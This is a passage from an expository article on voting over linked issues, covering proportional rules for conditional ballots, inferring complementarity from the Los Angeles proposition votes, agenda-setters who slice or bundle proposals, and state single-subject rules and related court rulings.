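issues, where *r* is the number of issues on which every member could be satisfied under some outcome. No rule can reach α = 1. For independent yes-or-no issues, known rules reach 1/2.

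Dependencies make this harder. Suppose four voters decide issues that come in linked pairs, each pair with four possible outcomes. For every pair, each voter accepts a different outcome, and any other outcome disappoints her on both issues. A rule that treats the four voters equally can satisfy each of them on only a quarter of the issues, so its α can't be above 1/4. If each issue has *d* possible answers and links to up to Δ others, then by the same argument α can't be above 1/*d*^(Δ+1).

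Brill and colleagues adapt two proportional rules to conditional ballots. In proportional approval voting, a voter who is satisfied on *u* issues adds 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/*u* to an outcome's score, so the first issue on which a voter is satisfied counts most. In their version of the Method of Equal Shares, voters spend their budgets on decisions instead of projects.

| Rule | Guaranteed α | For linked pairs of yes-or-no issues |
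|---|---|---|
| Conditional proportional approval voting | 1 / ((1 + Δ²)*d*^(Δ+1)) | 1/8 |
| Conditional equal shares | 1 / ((Δ + 1)*d*^(Δ+1)) | 1/8 |

The guarantee for proportional approval voting requires that any two issues on which a voter could be satisfied are far apart or unconnected in the global dependency graph. This excludes the bond voter, who cares about both halves of a linked pair. The guarantee for equal shares covers her because it requires only that a voter has an acceptable answer on each issue, however the issues it depends on are decided.

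An α of 1/8 is a very weak guarantee. With linked pairs, a group that makes up half the electorate needs at least 16 issues before the formula guarantees that even one member is satisfied on one of them. The rules may do better in practice, and Brill and colleagues leave open how far the guarantees can be improved.

Proportional approval voting is hard to compute even when voters state no conditions. Equal shares is normally fast to compute, but conditions can make it hard too. It stays fast if all voters have the same dependency graph and each issue depends on only a few others, or if the issues form small separate clusters, such as linked pairs.

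### Combinations that cannot happen

A town with one vacant plot can't build both a pool and a tennis court there, even if its residents want both. Barrot and Lang handle such cases by removing impossible outcomes before the count. Conditional minisum then picks the remaining outcome with the lowest total.

Lackner and Skowron (2022), in *Multi-Winner Voting with Approval Preferences*, note that in committee elections, a voter can't use an ordinary approval ballot to say that two candidates should never serve together. Yona and Kimelfeld (2025), in *Using Database Dependencies to Constrain Approval-Based Committee Voting*, let organizers impose such a restriction as a rule, using a database of facts about the candidates. In their example, a conference's program committee can't include both a researcher and that person's adviser. Ann is Bob's adviser, so they can't both serve, however many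 voters approve them.

Organizers can also impose requirements, such as having at least one member who has published on each topic. They can make a conflict conditional, for example by allowing an adviser and advisee to serve together only if the adviser has published on machine learning.

These rules can make it hard to find any eligible committee. Suppose no two members may share a university. If each candidate has only one affiliation, the organizers can keep the most approved candidate from each university and then choose the most approved of those. But Yona and Kimelfeld prove that when candidates can have several affiliations, even deciding whether an eligible committee exists is NP-complete.

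Other voters can outweigh a strong dislike, but not a restriction. Suppose the town has room for both facilities, voters 1 to 4 still oppose having both, and more people like voter 5 move in. On the conditional ballots, "both" always has 8 disappointments, two from each opponent. The pool alone has one for each person who wants both, so once there are nine of them, the town builds both. If there is only one plot, the town can't build both, however many people want it to.

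## Estimating interactions from votes

Few ballots ask voters about combinations, so researchers usually have only separate yes-or-no votes on each measure. If the same people tend to approve two measures, voters may value the two more together than apart (a positive *s*), or both measures may appeal to the same taste, so that people who want one also want the other for its own sake. Economists have the same problem with shopping data. Wang (2023), in *Testing and Identifying Substitution and Complementarity Patterns*, points out that people may buy many organic goods together because they like organic goods, even if no item makes another more useful.

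### The Los Angeles ballots

The 1990 ballots from Los Angeles County are unusually good data because they show how each person voted on every measure. Brams and colleagues recounted three of the propositions under yes-no voting. Proposition 130 would have banned clear-cutting and issued $742 million in bonds to buy redwood forests, Proposition 148 offered $340 million for water projects, and Proposition 149 offered $437 million for parks and recreation. About half the voters gave the same answer on all three.

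The votes on 148 and 149 were the most closely linked. Leaving out people who abstained on either one, the counts were:

| | Yes on 149 | No on 149 |
|---|---|---|
| Yes on 148 | 570,220 | 115,999 |
| No on 148 | 156,214 | 561,012 |

The odds ratio is a standard measure of how closely two such answers go together:

(570,220 × 561,012) / (115,999 × 156,214) ≈ 17.7

A ratio of 1 would mean the votes were unrelated. In Los Angeles, 83% of voters who supported the water measure also voted for the park measure, compared with 22% of those who opposed the water measure.

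Brams and colleagues take this clustering as further evidence that many voters saw the measures as related, but they also suspect that most people who voted the same way on all three had largely independent preferences. The measures were certainly related in subject, but voters needn't have wanted one because of another.

### How two groups can produce the same ballots

Suppose half the voters generally like environmental spending. Each has an 88% chance of voting yes on 148 and a 91% chance of voting yes on 149. For the other half, the chances are 10% and 13%. Nobody's vote on one measure depends on the other, so the odds ratio within each group is exactly 1. Together, the two groups produce almost the same ballots as Los Angeles:

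| Votes on 148 and 149 | Los Angeles | Two groups |
|---|---|---|
| Yes, yes | 40.6% | 40.7% |
| No, no | 40.0% | 39.7% |
| Yes, no | 8.3% | 8.3% |
| No, yes | 11.1% | 11.3% |

The combined odds ratio is about 17, even though the measures are not complements. Someone's vote on the water measure is evidence of which group she belongs to, and her group predicts her vote on the park measure.

Adding the forest measure doesn't rule out this explanation. Among people who voted on all three propositions, there were eight patterns of yes and no. Two groups with these chances of voting yes reproduce the shares of all eight almost exactly:

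| Share of voters | Forests (130) | Water (148) | Parks (149) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 52.5% | 77.5% | 82.5% | 92.7% |
| 47.5% | 22.6% | 11.4% | 6.3% |

The model's close fit shows that these ballots can be explained without an interaction. It is not evidence that Los Angeles really had two kinds of voter, because the model has seven adjustable numbers to match only seven independent shares, which makes a close fit unsurprising.

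A natural next step is to compare people who voted the same way on the third measure, since they should have more similar tastes:

| Pair | Odds ratio, all voters | Among no votes on the third | Among yes votes on the third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water and parks | 17.7 | 15.5 | 11.4 |
| Forests and parks | 7.9 | 5.9 | 4.3 |
| Forests and water | 5.2 | 2.5 | 1.9 |

Every association weakens, as we would expect if a shared taste explained them, but none disappears. The remaining associations don't establish complementarity. The two groups in the previous table would produce them too, because a vote on forests is only a rough guide to someone's general taste for environmental spending.

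More votes per person give a better guide to interactions. *Patterns of Voting on Ballot Propositions* (Dubin and Gerber, 1992) develops a model that treats the electorate as a mixture of voter types and estimates it from individual vote records. Tastes can also change over time. *The Common Good and Voter Polarization* (Kendall and Matsusaka, 2025) estimates that partisan polarization on California propositions roughly doubled between 1986 and 2020. That would tend to raise the odds ratio between two measures that divide the parties, even if voters saw no more interaction between the measures than before.

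### What a pair term means

One way to summarize ballots is a log-linear model, which gives each option a term *a* and each pair a term *b*. The probability that a voter says yes to exactly the options in a set S is then

P(S) ∝ exp( sum of *a*(i) for each option in S + sum of *b*(i, j) for each pair in S )

The pair term is the logarithm of the odds ratio between two votes, with all other votes held fixed. With only the water and park measures in the model, *b* is log 17.7, or about 2.9. If the model also includes forests but has only pair terms, the odds ratio for water and parks must be the same whichever way people voted on forests. The actual ratios were 15.5 and 11.4, so an exact fit needs a three-way term of about −0.3.

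So far, *b* only describes the ballots. Reading it as *s* requires assuming that each voter picks her favorite combination and that the unexplained part of her value for each combination follows a particular distribution (the logit), independently across combinations. *Stochastic Complementarity* (Manzini, Mariotti and Ülkü, 2014) shows that with two options, this model produces a positive association exactly when *s* is positive. But the independence assumption excludes the rival explanation, which is that hidden tastes raise the value of both options.

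Gentzkow therefore attaches the unexplained part to each option instead of each combination, and lets the two parts be correlated. Without prices, his two-option model has four unknowns: the average value of each option, the correlation and *s*. The ballots provide only three independent shares, which aren't enough to determine all four.

The gap is large enough to hide the sign of *s*. In the three invented electorates below, voters choose their favorite combination, and their separate values follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1:

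| *s* | Correlation between the two values | Average value of each option | Voters who approve each option alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | 0 | −0.5 | 31% |
| 0 | 0.82 | 0 | 50% |
| −0.25 | 0.96 | 0.125 | 55% |

In all three electorates, about 40% of voters say yes to both options, about 40% say no to both, just under 10% say yes only to the first, and just under 10% say yes only to the second. The odds ratio is always close to 18, and half the voters would approve the pair. Yet support for each option by itself ranges from 31% to 55% across the electorates. The ballots look the same even though the electorate with complements is close to joint-only approval and the one with substitutes is close to separate-only approval.

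Complementarity can also have no effect on the odds ratio. Suppose each voter allows for B's chance of passing, α, and votes yes on A if *v*(A) + α*s* is above zero. If all voters have the same interaction *s* and make the same forecast, the interaction makes them all readier to vote yes by the same amount. This raises support for both options but doesn't link a voter's two votes. If voters' separate values for A and B are uncorrelated, the odds ratio is 1, however strong the complementarity.

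### Corrections for whole sets

Aarts, Shmoys and Coy (2023), in *An Interpretable Determinantal Choice Model for Subset Selection*, describe most models of choices among sets as "additive with corrections", meaning that a set is worth the sum of its options' values plus a correction, *W*. In the pairwise model, *W* is the sum of the pair terms. A 2018 model by Benson, Kumar and Tomkins instead allows a correction of any size, but only for a limited number of sets. Their model suits data in which people repeatedly choose from the same few menus. It could also suit a long ballot where many people follow the same slate of recommendations, because one correction could cover the whole slate.

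If the three Los Angeles votes had been independent, about 179,000 people would have voted yes on all three. The actual number was 430,807. A positive correction for that set would make such ballots more likely in the model, but *W* has the same value whether voters cast them because the measures worked well together, because they liked environmental spending, or because a newspaper recommended all three.

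Aarts and colleagues connect these models to determinantal processes, which physicists first used for particles that repel each other. For two options, the probability of choosing both is proportional to *L*₁*L*₂ − *L*₁₂², where *L*₁ and *L*₂ measure the appeal of each option and *L*₁₂ measures their similarity. If *L*₁₂ is zero, the two choices are independent. If the options are identical, nobody chooses both. Because *L*₁₂² can't be negative, similarity can only make choosing both less likely, so the odds ratio can't exceed 1. The model is therefore useful for near-duplicates but not for the Los Angeles ballots.

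### Defining complementarity from frequencies alone

Manzini and colleagues drop the assumption that people maximize anything. They want a definition that works for free goods, such as a museum and a park, where researchers can't observe how people respond to prices. Votes have no prices either. Three of their candidate definitions are:

- **Correlation:** two options are complements if people who choose one are more likely than average to choose the other.
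- **Additivity:** they are complements if more people choose both than choose exactly one.
- **Maxmin:** they are complements if the share choosing both is larger than the share choosing either one alone, and substitutes if it is smaller than both of those shares.

Manzini and colleagues apply these definitions to Gentzkow's data on the *Washington Post*. Over five weekdays, 13.7% of people read both the print and online editions, 44.7% read only print, 4.3% read only online and 37.3% read neither. The Los Angeles votes on water and parks can go through the same tests:

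| Definition | *Washington Post* editions | Water and park measures |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation | Complements | Complements |
| Additivity | Substitutes | Complements |
| Maxmin | Independent | Complements |

The disagreement over the newspaper reflects a deeper conflict between correlation and a requirement that seems reasonable. If more people choose both options and no more choose just one, complements should remain complements. But suppose 30% choose both, 20% choose each one alone and 30% choose neither, which is a positive correlation. If the share choosing both rises to 55% and the share choosing neither falls to 5%, with the other shares unchanged, the correlation turns negative.

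It also seems reasonable that swapping "chose B" and "did not choose B" should turn complements into substitutes. Manzini and colleagues prove that no definition can satisfy both requirements if it treats the two options alike and allows them to be substitutes when nearly everyone chooses neither.

For ballot measures, it is hard to justify dropping the requirement that substitutes and complements swap when a proposal is reworded as its opposite, because the rewording flips the sign of *s*. Additivity can fail this requirement badly. It classifies reading the *Post* online and reading it in print as substitutes, but it does the same for reading it online and *not* reading it in print. Correlation always changes sign when one option is reversed, so it describes votes better.

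Their approach is still only descriptive, and Manzini and colleagues say it can't separate true complementarity from correlated tastes. All three definitions would classify the two invented groups of Los Angeles voters as seeing complements, even though neither group sees any interaction.

### Changing the appeal of one option

To separate the two explanations, a researcher needs a change that makes one option more attractive without directly affecting the other option or the interaction between them. If A and B are complements, making A more attractive should also raise support for B. If only a shared taste links them, support for B should stay the same.

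The three electorates with nearly identical ballots respond differently when A becomes 0.2 standard deviations more attractive to everyone. Support for B rises by about 3 percentage points where *s* is +1 and stays the same where *s* is zero. It falls by about 2.5 points where *s* is −0.25, because some voters switch from B to A.

Gentzkow used this idea on a survey of 16,179 adults in the Washington area. In the raw data, people who read the *Post* online were more likely to read it in print. Adjusting for age, education, income and other characteristics removed about two-thirds of the correlation, but it stayed positive. He then looked for things that made online reading easier without changing the appeal of print, such as internet access at work or a fast connection at home. If the editions were complements, people with these advantages should have read more print.

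In a simple version of Gentzkow's analysis, reading the online edition made someone about 40% less likely to read the print one, although he warns against taking the size literally. In his full model, removing the website would have added 27,000 print readers a day, or 1.5%. When the model left out differences in readers' tastes, the website looked like a strong complement that added $10.5 million a year to the print edition's profits. With those differences included, it reduced those profits by about $5.5 million.

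The conclusion depends on whether internet access is unrelated to a taste for print. People who enjoy reading may be more likely to get office jobs with internet access. When Gentzkow added detailed controls for occupation and industry, the estimated substitution became slightly stronger. That is reassuring, but it can't rule out every hidden difference.

An election would need something similar. A parks bond might name a new park close to some voters and far from others. If people near the site were more likely to vote for the parks bond and also for a water bond, that would suggest the two bonds are complements. But those people may have chosen the area because they like open space, and they may also care more about water. A survey could avoid this problem by randomly varying the description of one measure, as long as the change didn't affect how the two would work together.

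### Repeated choices and direct questions

Repeated choices by the same people can also help separate interactions from general taste, because general taste is fairly stable. Someone who sees two newspapers as complements will tend to read both on some days and neither on others. A news enthusiast who sees them as substitutes may read both often, but usually on different days. Gentzkow had limited evidence of this kind because the survey covered reading in the last 24 hours and the last five weekdays.

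Wang develops a method for fuller data of this kind. It assumes that each person has a fixed taste for each good, which can be related in any way to her other characteristics, and removes the effect of that taste by comparing her choices at different times. It needs at least one variable that affects the value of a good but not the interaction, such as the good's price. It also assumes that the random influences on a person's choices follow the same distribution in each period. The method can identify the sign of the interaction and put limits on its size without assuming that this distribution is a bell curve or has any other particular shape.

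The basic version assumes that the interaction between goods is the same for people with the same observed characteristics. If it differs among them in ways the data don't show, the method can only put bounds on the share of people who see the goods as complements. This is a serious restriction for votes because two policies can be substitutes for one voter and complements for another.

Elections rarely provide the data needed to estimate interactions. Secret ballots usually make it impossible to link a person's votes across elections, and the same two measures seldom come back. The Los Angeles records contain up to 28 votes per person, but each is a single vote on a different measure. They therefore provide a lot of evidence about general tastes but very little about how a person's vote on parks would change if the water measure became more attractive.

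The most direct method is to ask people about combinations, as some survey experiments do. A voter's ranking of all four outcomes shows the sign of her *s* if her preferences are nonseparable, but a separable ranking is consistent with either sign. Finding the value of *s* requires asking how much she values each outcome.

### Detecting interactions in budgeting ballots

In *Detecting and taking Project Interactions into account in Participatory Budgeting*, Durand and Pascual (2024) try to find interactions without asking voters to declare them. Their method uses knapsack ballots, on which each voter picks projects that fit within the city's budget. On an ordinary approval ballot, someone who wants a playground near her home may tick every playground on the list. On a knapsack ballot, she is more likely to pick one and spend the rest of the budget on something else, so substitutes should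 appear together on the same ballot less often.

The method compares how often voters pick a set of projects together with how often they would if each choice were independent. For a pair, the interaction term is

*m*(A, B) = [share picking both − (share picking A × share picking B)] × combined cost

Larger sets have similar terms. A single project is valued at its cost, and the value of a set is the sum of all the terms within it. The method raises a negative term when necessary so that adding a project never lowers a set's value.

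A budget limit can keep two projects off the same ballot, because a voter may not be able to afford both. Durand and Pascual checked 247 real elections with such a limit. On average, 56% of projects cost less than a tenth of the budget, and voters used only 66% of the available money. Most voters could have added another project, so they argue that cost is usually not why two projects rarely appear together.

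Shared taste is harder to distinguish from an interaction between projects. In one of Durand and Pascual's examples, 12 voters choose among eight projects that cost 1 each, with a budget of 4. Six voters pick projects 1 and 2, and the other six pick projects 3 and 4. Each voter adds two of the remaining four projects. Everyone who picks project 1 also picks project 2, so the method gives that pair a term of (1/2 − 1/4) × 2 = +0.5. Durand and Pascual conclude that 1 and 2 are probably a strong pair, as are 3 and 4. But the same ballots would result if six voters lived near projects 1 and 2, six lived near projects 3 and 4, and each wanted both projects near home. The budget limit doesn't help distinguish these explanations.

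Their examples from Warsaw have the same ambiguity. In 2017, voters in one neighborhood picked a sports court and a playground together less often than expected, which the method treats as substitution. In 2018, voters often picked new paths and new lighting for the same park together, which it treats as complementarity. Both results are plausible, but the court and the playground may appeal to different people, such as athletes and parents, and regular users of the park may want paths and lighting for separate reasons. Distance from home could help identify interactions between projects in different places, but not between two projects in the same park.

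Durand and Pascual also prove that their value function has several properties they consider desirable. For example, a set of projects that voters only ever pick together is worth at least the sum of its parts, and a set whose projects never appear on the same ballot is worth at most that sum. The proofs show that the formula consistently applies the assumption that picking projects together signals an interaction, but they can't show that this assumption is correct.

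The method can also fail to use its estimates, because it measures a voter's satisfaction by the value of the funded projects *that she picked*. If nobody picks both C and D, which is the clearest sign of substitution the method can find, their negative term never enters anyone's satisfaction.

In Durand and Pascual's opening example, four voters have a budget of 9, and the projects cost 2 (A), 3 (B), 3 (C), 1 (D) and 1 (E). The ballots are A, B, D and E; A, B and C; C and E; and A, B and D. Without interactions, funding A, B, C and D ties with funding A, B, C and E. Durand and Pascual say the set with E is better, because C and D have a negative interaction while C and E don't. But total satisfaction, computed with their pair terms, is about 26.2 for the set with D and 23.6 for the set with E. The set with D scores higher because voters who picked D also picked A and B, and the formula never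 applies the penalty for combining C with D.

In tests on real elections, the method chose a different set of projects from additive counting in 35% of cases. On average across all the elections, 28.5% of the money went to different projects. The estimated interactions can therefore change the outcome a lot, but these results don't show that the new outcomes are better for voters.

Another result from Durand and Pascual suggests that a city may gain little by switching from a simple vote count to their method, even if every interaction the method detects is real. They compared the best set of projects under their method with the set chosen by the usual count, which funds projects in order of votes. The best set's total value was only 0.28% higher on average, even though they measured value with the method's own interaction terms. They present this as good news, because the simple rule is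 fast and gets very close to the best result.

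## Who decides what is packaged, and the rules that limit it

Whoever writes a ballot or a bill decides which options people vote on together. In the three-voter example from Hasen and Matsusaka, two projects pass as a package but fail as separate questions, so whoever chooses the format also chooses the result. A proposer who can split options before packaging them has even more power.

### Slicing and bundling

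Câmara and Eguia (2017), in *Slicing and Bundling*, model a proposer who wants a legislature to adopt a platform of several policies. She has no vote, but she writes all the bills. The model works as follows:

1. The proposer chooses a list of bills. Each bill contains some fraction of each policy, from none to all of it, and the fractions of any one policy can't add up to more than the whole.
2. Legislators vote on the bills one by one. For each policy in a bill, a legislator multiplies the fraction by her value for the whole policy. She votes yes if the sum is zero or more.
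3. Every bill with at least *q* votes passes.

In the model, policies don't interact and half a policy is worth half as much as the whole, so a legislator's vote on one bill doesn't depend on what happens to the others.

In their first example, three legislators decide by simple majority:

| Legislator | Education | Gun control | Taxes | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | −2 | −2 | −1 |
| 2 | −2 | 3 | −2 | −1 |
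| 3 | −2 | −2 | 3 | −1 |

Each policy fails two to one by itself, and all three together fail unanimously. The proposer can pass any two as a package. For example, a package of education and gun control is worth 1 to each of legislators 1 and 2. But the third policy then fails, because no policy is left to combine it with.

Slicing lets her pass the whole platform. She writes three bills, each combining half of one policy with half of another. The bill with half of education and half of gun control is worth 1.5 − 1 = 0.5 to each of legislators 1 and 2, so they pass it. The other two bills pass likewise. Each legislator gains 0.5 from each of the two bills she supports and loses 2 from the one she opposes, so all three end up worse off than if they had passed nothing. They can foresee this, but no legislator gains by voting against a bill that benefits her.

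Câmara and Eguia prove a more general result. Suppose some bill can pass, but enough legislators to block a bill prefer the status quo to the whole platform. Then, unless the rule is unanimity, at least that many legislators, a majority under simple majority rule, end up no better off than under the status quo. If fewer did, enough legislators to pass a bill would still be clearly better off, and the proposer could add more of what they dislike. The proposer never needs more bills than there are policies.

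They also find two rules that curb the proposer when all legislators rank the policies and the status quo in the same order. One is to require unanimity, and the other is to allow only one bill. In their second example, there are two legislators and a bill needs only one vote. Both value education at 2. They value gun control at −1 and −3, and taxes at −6 and −5. The first row below gives the proposer's best plan, and the others give the result of the same example under different rules:

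| Rule | What passes | Legislator 1 | Legislator 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One vote, any number of bills | Education, gun control, 1/5 of taxes | −0.2 | −2 |
| One vote, one bill | Education, gun control, 1/6 of taxes | 0 | −1.83 |
| Unanimity | Education, 2/3 of gun control | 1.33 | 0 |
| One vote, one policy per bill | Education | 2 | 2 |

Câmara and Eguia see the one-bill result as theoretical support for omnibus bills, which cover many subjects at once. Here, though, the limit barely helps, and keeping each policy in its own bill works much better, because part of an unwelcome policy is still unwelcome. But this rule would also block packages that benefit the group, such as the two projects in the three-voter example.

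Slicing wouldn't work for a policy that is useless unless adopted whole, such as building a bridge. Câmara and Eguia leave interactions between policies for later work.

### Packages that defeat the majority

Even a proposer who can't split proposals up can do a lot of damage. Jones, Chervenak and Christakis (2023), in *It Is Easy For Multi-Issue Bundles To Advance Anti-Democratic Agendas*, consider an agenda-setter who wants the minority position to win on every issue. Voters in their model have separable preferences and care equally about all issues, so each supports a package if she agrees with it on more than half of the issues it covers.

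In one example, seven voters face a package of nine issues. Each voter likes four of the issues and dislikes five, so all seven vote against the package. Yet seven of the nine issues have majority support, because the yes votes are spread evenly across those seven issues, four for each.

Sorting the issues by popularity doesn't necessarily help. In another example, 13 voters consider 21 issues, with the 11 popular ones in one package and the 10 unpopular ones in another. The popular package fails with two votes in favor, and the unpopular one passes with three against, so the group gets the minority position on all 21 issues.

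Splitting a package can also serve the agenda-setter. Jones and colleagues describe 15 issues that fail six to one as a single package but pass when split into two, each by four to three. This happens even though no voter's preference on one issue depends on the outcome of another. In simulations with random preferences, splitting a package in two at random reversed the result on every issue about 3% to 9% of the time.

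A simulation tested how often an agenda-setter could succeed, using random electorates with 13 issues and every possible division of those issues into odd-sized packages. In almost every electorate, at least one division defeated the majority on more than two-thirds of the issues. In the worst case, the majority lost on 12 of the 13.

They then used answers from a 2020 American survey to create 1,000 imaginary committees, each with 10 Democrats, 10 Republicans and 11 others. For every committee, there was a way to divide 11 issues so that the majority lost on more than half of them. The majority could usually be defeated on seven or eight issues, and in one committee on ten.

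These committees were probably easier to manipulate than real ones. The researchers dropped the four issues with the most agreement and everyone who was neutral on any of the remaining 11, which left 844 of about 8,300 respondents. The agenda-setter also knew everyone's views, and everyone voted honestly. A party leader in a legislature might know nearly that much about members' views, but the sponsor of a ballot measure would not know that much about voters'.

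Packages do slightly more good than harm when nobody designs them to defeat the majority. For *n* voters and *m* evenly contested issues, Jones and colleagues estimate the average benefit of a vote on a single package as

2 / (π√(*nm*))

on a scale where 1 means that every voter gets her way on everything and −1 means that none ever does. With 101 voters and 101 issues, this is only about 0.006. Dividing the issues at random into *k* packages multiplies the benefit by about √*k*, so nine packages would triple it.

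Jones and colleagues show that it is easy to build packages whose parts would lack majority support if legislators voted on them separately. This doesn't imply, as they say it does, that a high proportion of existing law fits that description, because their results don't show how many such packages legislatures have built.

### Single-subject and separate-vote rules

Many American state constitutions restrict packaging. Briffault, in *The Single-Subject Rule*, counts 43 states that limit each act of the legislature to one subject. Many of these rules date from the early or middle nineteenth century, and courts have issued thousands of decisions on them. Since 1948, California has also applied the rule to initiatives, which citizens put on the ballot by petition. California and nearly 30 other states also have a separate-vote rule, which requires a separate vote on each amendment to the state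 constitution.

A dispute over California's 2004 election shows how the rules work. Proposition 62, an initiative, would have let primary voters choose any candidate and sent the top two to the general election, regardless of party. The Legislature responded with an amendment that guaranteed each party's leading candidate a place in the general election. In the same measure, it proposed selling surplus state property to repay bonds. Supporters of Proposition 62 sued, arguing that the bond provision made the package more attractive by appearing to save voters millions of dollars.

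An appeals court split the measure into Propositions 60 and 60A. Voters then rejected Proposition 62 and passed both 60 and 60A. The primary amendment passed on its own, so it evidently didn't need the bond provision.

The California Supreme Court held in *Californians for Open Primary v. McPherson* (2006) that the separate-vote rule limits the Legislature, rejecting the Legislature's argument that the rule protected its choice of packages from interference by other officials. Under the rule, the parts of an amendment must be "reasonably germane to a common theme, purpose, or subject", which is also California's test for a single subject. The test is lenient, although a theme as broad as "government" doesn't count. The Legislature didn't even argue that primaries and surplus property shared a subject.

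Oregon is much stricter. Since 1998, its courts have rejected any measure that makes two or more substantive changes to the constitution that aren't "closely related". In 2002, Oregon's Supreme Court struck down term limits that voters had adopted ten years earlier, because the measure covered both state and federal offices. The California Supreme Court declined to follow Oregon, partly because California's separate-vote rule applies only to the Legislature, so a stricter test would have made it harder for legislators than for initiative sponsors to propose amendments.

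The court also ruled that judges shouldn't split an improper package. An amendment needs two-thirds of each house to reach the ballot, and neither half of this one had won that support separately. If judges could split packages, two factions could combine amendments that would each fail alone, pass them together, and wait for a court to separate them. The court still left Propositions 60 and 60A in force, because voters had approved each one separately and no legislator could have foreseen the split.

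Hasen and Matsusaka see a similar risk in letting courts remove part of a measure after an election. Sponsors could add a popular provision to get the measure passed, and a court could later strike that provision and leave the rest.

The 2006 opinion also describes an episode relevant to Kadane's evidence about constitutional revisions, which compared states that voted on different texts. In June 1970, California voters rejected Proposition 5, a partial revision of the constitution. The Legislature divided its contents into two measures for November, and voters passed at least one of them, on procedures for amending the constitution. This comes closer to testing the same text both as a package and in parts, but the label also changed from "revision" to "amendment", and different people may have voted in the two elections.

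### Logrolls and riders

Courts usually justify these rules as a defense against logrolling, but they use the word for two practices. The first, logrolling in the strict sense, is combining options that would each fail alone so that they pass together. The second is attaching an unpopular option, called a rider, to a popular one.

Suppose three voters value option A at 5, 5 and −1, and a rider B at −2, −2 and 3. Separately, A would pass two to one and B would fail two to one. The package is worth 3, 3 and 2 to them, so it passes unanimously, although voters 1 and 2 would rather have A alone.

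With separable preferences, a majority always prefers the popular part alone to the package with the rider. The rider passes only because voters can't choose the popular part alone. In a logroll, separate votes would pass neither option, and a majority prefers the package to passing neither. Gilbert (2005) argues that riding is distinct from logrolling and more threatening, and that logrolling is not necessarily harmful. A rider can still benefit the group as a whole, for example if voter 3 valued B at 10.

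In September 2026, a court in Washington State struck down an initiative that voters had passed in 2024 to protect access to natural gas. The initiative required some utilities and local governments to provide gas, restricted the state's building codes, limited local air-quality regulators, and repealed parts of a decarbonization law. In *Climate Solutions, et al. v. State of Washington, et al* (2026), the court defined logrolling as attaching unpopular provisions to more popular, unrelated ones, which is the definition of a rider.

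According to OPB's *Natural gas initiative ruled unconstitutional by Washington state Supreme Court* (2026), six of the nine justices found that the initiative covered four distinct subjects. They said it was impossible to know which of the four, if any, would have won a majority alone. The court therefore didn't have to show that the initiative contained a rider or a logroll. The Building Industry Association of Washington, which had defended the initiative, said the court had rejected the will of nearly two million voters and warned that the ruling put many of the Legislature's laws in doubt.

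Other challenges in 2026 had mixed results. Arizona's Supreme Court allowed Proposition 144, a package of changes to election law, to go to voters as one measure (Fischer, *Court rules proposed election-law changes can go to Arizona voters*, 2026). In Nebraska, the state's top elections official ruled that a proposed measure that would have restricted certain legislation on voter-approved laws and on petitioning was too broad (News From The States, *Evnen rules Respect Nebraska Voters petition violates single-subject requirement*, 2026).

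### The separability test

Whether two provisions share a subject depends on how broadly someone describes the subject. Cooter and Gilbert (2010), in *Reply to Hasen and Matsusaka*, defend a test based on voters' preferences instead. A court would require separate measures if most voters' preferences are separable, meaning that they can judge each provision independently. Sponsors could combine the provisions if most voters' view of one depends on whether the other passes.

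The strongest argument for the test is that it fits the ballot to what voters can express. When voters have separable preferences, they can answer each question without knowing the result of the other, so separate votes let them say what they want on both. Those with nonseparable preferences have to guess the other result, which can lead to the bad outcomes described earlier. If a sports team and its stadium are put to a single vote, these voters at least know what they will get.

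The test also protects majority rule. When all preferences are separable, a package can pass after its parts fail only if there is a majority cycle. In that case, the majority for the package has no more authority than the majority for dropping one of its parts. Cooter and Gilbert argue that "majority will" is meaningful only when voters decide one dimension of policy at a time.

Cooter and Gilbert's remaining argument relies on the Coase theorem from economics, which holds that people will bargain their way to an efficient outcome if bargaining is easy. Legislators can negotiate, but thousands of voters can't, and the sponsors who write initiatives don't represent them. Cooter and Gilbert therefore expect the average logroll in an initiative to be harmful.

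Hasen and Matsusaka object that the test would also forbid beneficial logrolls, such as the one in their three-voter example. They add that groups with different aims may combine their proposals simply to share the cost of getting on the ballot. Cooter and Gilbert accept that a particular logroll can be beneficial, but reply that the average effect of logrolls is what matters.

Neither side has data on the average. The bargaining argument gives a reason to doubt that a sponsor's package is the best possible one, but the package is harmful only if it is worse than the result of separate votes, which can also be far from the best possible.

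The test can also split options that belong together. In the earlier bell-curve example of joint-only approval, the package is the Condorcet winner, but fewer than half the voters have nonseparable preferences. The test would therefore require separate votes, and both options would fail if voters expected them to.

The test can also allow a package that makes little sense. In the town with five voters, four have nonseparable preferences about the pool and the tennis court, so the test would let a sponsor combine the two. The package would fail four to one and leave the town with neither, although everyone would prefer either one alone to neither.

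Hasen and Matsusaka also have practical objections. Courts would learn about separability mainly from polls, whose results depend on wording. Campaigns could also try to change the answers, for example by advertising that same-sex marriage and civil unions are the "same issue". Judges would then face conflicting polls and have to rely on intuition. The test would not necessarily reduce confusion either, because it would allow a complicated measure with linked parts but forbid a simple one that closed schools on Lincoln's birthday and built a library.

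### Evidence on judges

Strict tests already produce results that are hard to reconcile. On one day in March 2006, Florida's Supreme Court applied its "oneness of purpose" test to two initiatives. It struck down one that would have created a redistricting commission and required single-member districts, but upheld another that limited marriage to one man and one woman and also banned similar civil unions. A Georgia court struck down a measure much like the marriage initiative, although a higher court later reversed that decision.

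Hasen and Matsusaka studied more than 700 votes by appellate judges in over 150 single-subject cases from five states between 1997 and 2006. They used each judge's party to infer whether the judge would agree with the policy. In states with aggressive enforcement, judges upheld 83% of initiatives they were likely to agree with and 42% of those they were likely to oppose. In states with restrained enforcement, party made little difference.

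*What's Next for the Single Subject Rule?* (2011) calls the effect huge by the standards of research on judges' votes. It argues that the effect emerges because judges have no neutral principle to guide them, not because they are deliberately partisan. It recommends that courts enforce the rule with restraint and let voters decide whether they want package legislation.

Cooter and Gilbert draw the opposite conclusion from the same evidence. If judges follow their politics because existing tests are vague, a more objective test should leave fewer cases in which politics can affect the ruling. It should also reduce lawsuits, because sponsors would know in advance how to comply.

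The data can't settle this disagreement because the cases predate the test's publication. The data are strong evidence against enforcing a vague rule aggressively, though states with aggressive courts may differ from other states in more than their legal test. Whether the separability test would do better depends largely on whether polls can give judges clear answers. The earlier survey evidence is discouraging, because question wording and order changed how many people seemed to have nonseparable preferences.

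### When two incompatible measures both pass

Single-subject rules limit what goes into one measure, but two separate measures can still contradict each other. Under California's constitution, if voters pass two conflicting measures at the same election, the one with more yes votes prevails where they conflict.

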